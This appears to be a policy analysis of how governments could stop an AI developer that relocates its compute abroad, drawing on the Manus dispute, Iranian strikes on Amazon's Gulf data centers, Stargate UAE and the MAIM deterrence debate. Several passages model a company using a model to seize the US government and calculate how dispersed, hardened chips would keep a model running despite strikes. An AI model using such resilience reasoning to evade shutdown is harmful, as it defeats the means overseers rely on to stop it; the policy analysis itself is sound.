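Singapore played a much smaller part in the dispute over Manus, the AI startup that China forced Meta to give up. Manus had moved more thoroughly than most companies could. After an American firm, Benchmark, led a $75 million investment in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, dismissed dozens of employees and reincorporated its parent company in Singapore. It moved without asking Chinese regulators, according to Reuters' sources in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By the time China issued the order in April 2026, Manus's staff were working in Meta's Singapore offices.

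Singapore therefore had the legal entity, the offices and most of the staff, while China had the two founders. Reuters noted at the time that it wasn't clear how China could undo a deal involving a Singaporean company. China didn't have to, because Meta obeyed. From the start of June, Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

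Meta hasn't given its reasons publicly, and it had said that the purchase complied fully with the law. The founders' position probably mattered, since Meta had bought the company largely for its people. Meta also earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, which gave it another reason not to fight.

Singapore did not intervene. Its government said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a headline in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). A host that has done nothing wrong can stay out of such a dispute, which is nearly as bad as a handover for a company that needs protection. But nobody seems to have asked Singapore to seize or deport anyone, so the case doesn't show how it would have responded.

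Manus's managers and earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, agreed to buy it back for about $2 billion. Beijing then planned to let the founders travel again, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Hoje Macau's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Tencent was to have only a minority stake, and Manus was to stay in Singapore. But in September the company began hiring a team to make products for China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback*. By October it was back in the Chinese AI race with $500 million, according to Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026).

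China regained much of its influence without bringing the company home. Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, wrote after the order that regulators may now consider where a technology came from, where the founders are and how a company moved, as well as where it is incorporated. American officials could consider the same factors for a developer that built its models in California.

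A frontier developer would have more to offer a host than Manus did. Manus didn't train its own model, and its product ran on Western ones, according to The Standard's *China blocks US$2 billion foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). Singapore had no data center full of Manus's chips, no state investment in the company and no oil company relying on its software. The Emirates would have all three with OpenAI, so they would find it harder to stay out of a dispute. Washington also couldn't easily hold the founders as Beijing did, so it would have to put more of its pressure on the Emirates.

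## Whether armed force could reach data centers abroad

If the Emirati government refused to shut down a defiant company's data center, Washington could still use pressure, sabotage or open force. The US military could certainly destroy a building in Abu Dhabi, but it is much less clear that a president would attack a partner's territory or that an attack would stop the company's model. The war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, provides the first evidence of what happens to large data centers when they are hit.

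### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to a company statement reported by Fortune (2026). The strikes also cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some cases, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

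Amazon divides each cloud region into zones, each made up of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. But in the Bahrain region, one of the three zones failed in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

Some of the strikes in Bahrain are better documented than others. Amazon has confirmed the damage from March and April. Bahrain's interior ministry said of the April attack only that crews were dealing with a fire at a company's facility, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*, which cites the Financial Times for the link to Amazon. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit two sites, in Zallaq and Askar, and released satellite pictures of the damage. Bloomberg compared these with coarser images from a European satellite, and Adam Farrar, a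 senior geoeconomics analyst, confirmed damage at both sites but couldn't tell how much, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon*. Amazon declined to comment. Washington had asked two American satellite companies to limit their pictures of the region, which makes such claims harder to check. Since Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, the July strikes probably interrupted few customers.

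In mid-September, Amazon said it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of its three Emirati zones and was still working on the other two. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Amazon plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

### The threat to Stargate UAE and the new plans

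In early April, the Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the Iranian government, published a video in which a military spokesman threatened to attack Stargate UAE if the United States struck Iranian energy facilities, according to *To je nova tarča Irana* (2026), a report on the Slovenian news site Siol. The video showed a patch of desert that looked empty on Google's map, then what it presented as the hidden complex. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, the base that American forces use. There seems to be no public report of a strike on Stargate UAE itself.

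In September, Reuters reported that the Emirates were revising the plan for the five-gigawatt campus. The report, carried by The Straits Times, relied on six unnamed people, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the single 26-square-kilometer campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and some underground buildings. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north. Two people expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection.

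Reuters couldn't find out how close the Emirates were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and deadlines. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. Some headlines made the change sound settled, including Stan's (2026) *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, but that article says The Next Web had not confirmed the plan.

On November 17, the UAE government's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that operators must secure data centers "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). That fits the reported plan but doesn't confirm it, and no Emirati official seemed to have publicly confirmed it by early December.

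The danger that prompted the review has not passed. In August, the Emirates said Iran had fired two ballistic missiles at ships off their coast, and they cut economic ties with Tehran, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran warns Gulf countries against helping US after UAE cuts trade ties* (2026). At the end of that month, Iran attacked bases in the Emirates and Jordan, The Media Line's *Iran Targets UAE, Jordan Bases After US Larak Island Strike* (2026) reports. In October, senior Iranian strategists were calling for attacks on the Emirates, including Dubai's airport, according to *From Neighbor to Target*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington.

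Construction has continued despite this, but foreign partners may lose patience. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects Western cloud companies to hedge by spreading their sites around the world. He said the Gulf's giant projects could end up as expensive buildings with no servers unless those companies make long-term commitments, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic version of a Bloomberg report. The war could therefore limit how much of a developer's compute ends up in the Gulf, whatever the US government does.

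### Damaging a building and stopping a model

Large data centers are easy to find and easy to damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the cloud runs on buildings that have an address. If Iran could disable several of them while fighting the United States and Israel, the US military could do at least as much. The skeptic who would cut the power to a company's data centers is therefore right that it is physically possible to shut them down, even abroad.

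Destroying a data center would not destroy a model if the developer also kept its weights on a few drives in another country. Amazon customers with data in Bahrain recovered if they had copies in other regions, but those without copies lost their data.

But Amazon's customers could move to its working computers in other regions. A developer that had broken with Washington would have few places to run its backup, so an attack would hurt it mainly by destroying chips it couldn't replace.

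Spreading the chips over many sites would make an attack less effective. Suppose the Emirates put 10,000 chips at each of ten sites and an attacker disabled nine of the sites. The last one could still run 1,250 copies of a trillion-weight model, at eight chips per copy. If each copy worked on 50 tasks at once, the site could handle 62,500 tasks, a tenth of the original number. That would be far too few to serve the public but might be enough for a small group with a plan of its own. To stop the model, the attacker would have to disable all ten sites or persuade the government that controls their electricity to cut it off.

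Dispersal would make training harder, though, because distance slows the constant exchange of data among chips, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains. A signal in optical fiber takes about a millisecond to travel to a site 100 kilometers away and back, during which one of the chips planned for Stargate UAE could do about 2.5 trillion operations. Developers can reduce this delay by having each site work alone for longer between exchanges, but this complicates training and may make it less efficient. A dispersed network would therefore make a defiant company's current model safer but reduce its chance of developing the next one.

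Walls, interceptors and underground halls built to protect the site from Iran would also protect it from other attackers. They would make an American attack harder too, though probably by less than an Iranian one, because the United States has a much stronger air force. The United States has good reasons to help harden the site now, since American companies are to use it and American troops are next door. This would make an American attack somewhat harder, but the United States will probably never launch one. Hardening would not reduce the host government's control over the site, because the government can turn off the power to an underground data center as easily as to any other.

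### Why an American strike would differ from an Iranian one

Iran was already at war with the United States when it attacked the Amazon sites, and it saw the Gulf states as helping its enemy. The Emirates cut economic ties with Iran in August, but Iran had much less to lose there than the United States does. An American strike on Stargate UAE would hit a country that hosts American forces and has promised huge investments in the United States. It would probably destroy chips that belong to G42, which the Emirati president's brother controls, and it could kill American engineers.

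It would also normally be illegal. The UN Charter forbids force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", and it makes no exception for a target that belongs to the attacker's own citizens. There are three main ways for such an attack to be lawful:

- The host could consent. But a host that consented could simply send its own police and cut the power, so nobody would need to bomb anything.
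- The UN Security Council could authorize force. China and Russia can veto that, and so can the United States, Britain and France.
- The United States could claim self-defense against an armed attack. A company that ignored a court order or a safety rule would not have attacked anyone.

The claim of self-defense would be more plausible if the company used its model to cripple American hospitals or power plants from Abu Dhabi. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack, but one that killed people might. The United States has also argued, for instance to justify its strikes in Syria since 2014, that it may use force against a group abroad if the local government is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Many governments reject this theory, and it would be awkward to use against the Emirates, whose police could quickly stop the company.

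The presence of American troops at Al Dhafra would not make force more lawful. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes using troops stationed in another country in ways that violate the agreement with that country. Sending soldiers from the base into the data center without the host government's permission would fit that definition.

The law doesn't always stop American presidents from using force, and the United States has used it on partners' territory. In January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani at Baghdad's airport without Iraq's consent. Iraq's parliament voted within days to expel American troops, but the troops stayed. In November 2011, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border in what Washington called a mistake. Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes to Afghanistan for about seven months and made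 the Americans leave an air base.

These partnerships survived, so a strike in the Emirates might do less damage to relations than diplomats would predict. But Soleimani commanded forces that had fought Americans, and the Pakistani deaths were unintended. A deliberate attack on a project that two presidents unveiled together would be much harder to explain. It would also worry other countries that host American bases. When Israel bombed a building in Qatar in September 2025 to kill leaders of Hamas, President Trump responded with an order promising to defend Qatar against armed attack. He would have trouble persuading Gulf rulers to trust that promise if American aircraft bombed Abu Dhabi.

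A president might still accept these consequences if a company were about to use a model running in Abu Dhabi to take over the US government and the Emirates were stalling. A chip cutoff would take months to have much effect, so force would be the only fast option left. This case is very narrow because it requires a company dangerous enough to justify an attack, a host that refuses to act, and a president who isn't part of the plot.

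### Pressure short of an attack

Washington could also put military pressure on the Emirates by delaying deliveries of interceptors, giving them less warning of incoming missiles or moving aircraft elsewhere. The Emirates need American help against Iran, so even a hint of this would get Emirati officials' attention within hours.

A threat to withdraw American protection has its own problems. The Emirates would not be helpless, because they bought some of their air defenses from South Korea. American companies have other sites and employees in the country that Washington would want to protect. American forces also use the base for operations against Iran, which would welcome their departure. Washington could more easily offer extra protection in return for closing the site than take away the protection it already provides.

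A break with Washington might make Iran less likely to attack the data center, since its spokesman had threatened companies in the region with ties to the United States or Israel. But the site would still be next to an air base that Iran has reasons to attack, at least until American forces left.

| What Washington could do | What it would achieve | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the Emirates more protection or more chips for closing the site | A full shutdown, if they agree | A high price, and other hosts asking for the same |
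| Withhold military help | Nothing directly, but strong pressure on the host | Iranian attacks on a partner and on American companies |
| Sabotage the site secretly | An interruption until the operators repair it | A serious dispute if the Emirates found out |
| Attack the site openly | The loss of many or all of the chips there | Deaths, American bases and other alliances |

Secret sabotage is the closest thing to an attack that a president might plausibly order. It would still violate Emirati sovereignty, but both governments could pretend it hadn't happened. The company would keep its weights and staff, and would know that somebody was trying to stop it.

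### The theory that states will sabotage each other's AI

A well-known argument holds that governments would attack AI projects they feared. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It goes roughly as follows:

1. A state that got far enough ahead in AI could dominate all the others, or could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.
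2. Its rivals would therefore want to stop it before it got there.
3. They could do so, because AI projects depend on large, exposed facilities that are easy to sabotage.
4. Each state knows this, so none dares to make an all-out attempt at dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the current situation. Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open attacks on data centers. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke them and to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

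Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a government could miss a rival's breakthrough, react too late, or find that its sabotage only delayed the rival. A nuclear power, by contrast, can count on noticing a large attack and being able to retaliate. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr pointed out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens a preventive attack on a country that has not attacked anyone. Such an attack could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

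In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that counting chips and data centers is a poor way to measure progress, because a better algorithm can produce a sudden advance that satellites would not detect. He also worried that the spying needed to find out more would look like preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a serious attempt at dominance would need too many people and computers to hide, and that a threat can deter even if its exact trigger is vague.

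The Iranian attacks support the third step of the argument, that large data centers are exposed, but they are little evidence for the other steps because they were ordinary acts of war against valuable property. Iran justified its strikes in Bahrain by citing Amazon's alleged support for American military operations, not fear of what Amazon's AI might become, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. It threatened Stargate UAE to deter attacks on its own energy facilities.

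The Emirates' reaction counts slightly against MAIM, which holds that a threatened state will hold back. After Iran publicly threatened their most important AI site, the Emirates kept building and looked for ways to protect it. The comparison isn't perfect, since Iran never demanded that the Emirates slow their AI work and would not have been satisfied if they had. Still, a government that can afford concrete and interceptors may prefer them to slowing down, and once its sites are safer it has less to fear from sabotage.

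### When the host is a partner and the target is a company

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) concerns rival states that have few other ways to influence each other. Washington has many ways to influence an American company in Abu Dhabi, including chip licenses, sanctions, and the employees' passports and families, and it can bargain with the host government. It would try most of these before attacking, so an American threat to strike the company's data centers would be less credible than a threat by China or Russia to strike an American project it feared.

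The theory fits a company better than a rival state in one respect, because American officials would know far more about a developer that started in California than about a secret Chinese laboratory. They could question its former employees, suppliers and cloud providers, and its older models would be on American servers. Arnold's objection is therefore weaker in the case of a company, at least until the company trains a new model abroad.

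An American threat of sabotage would mostly give the Emirates another reason to shut the company down, because Emirati owners would hold the buildings and probably the chips, and would lose billions of dollars if someone destroyed them. The company's leaders could lose the use of the chips, but the threat might have little effect on them if they expected to take power within weeks and didn't care what happened to the site afterward.

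A developer that moves abroad might face more danger from other states than from its own government. American nuclear weapons discourage almost everyone from attacking a data center in Texas. The United Arab Emirates has no nuclear weapons, and Iran has already struck its territory. If China or Russia feared what a runaway American developer was building in Abu Dhabi, sabotaging it there would be less risky than in Texas, especially if the US government no longer wanted to protect the company or even welcomed the sabotage.
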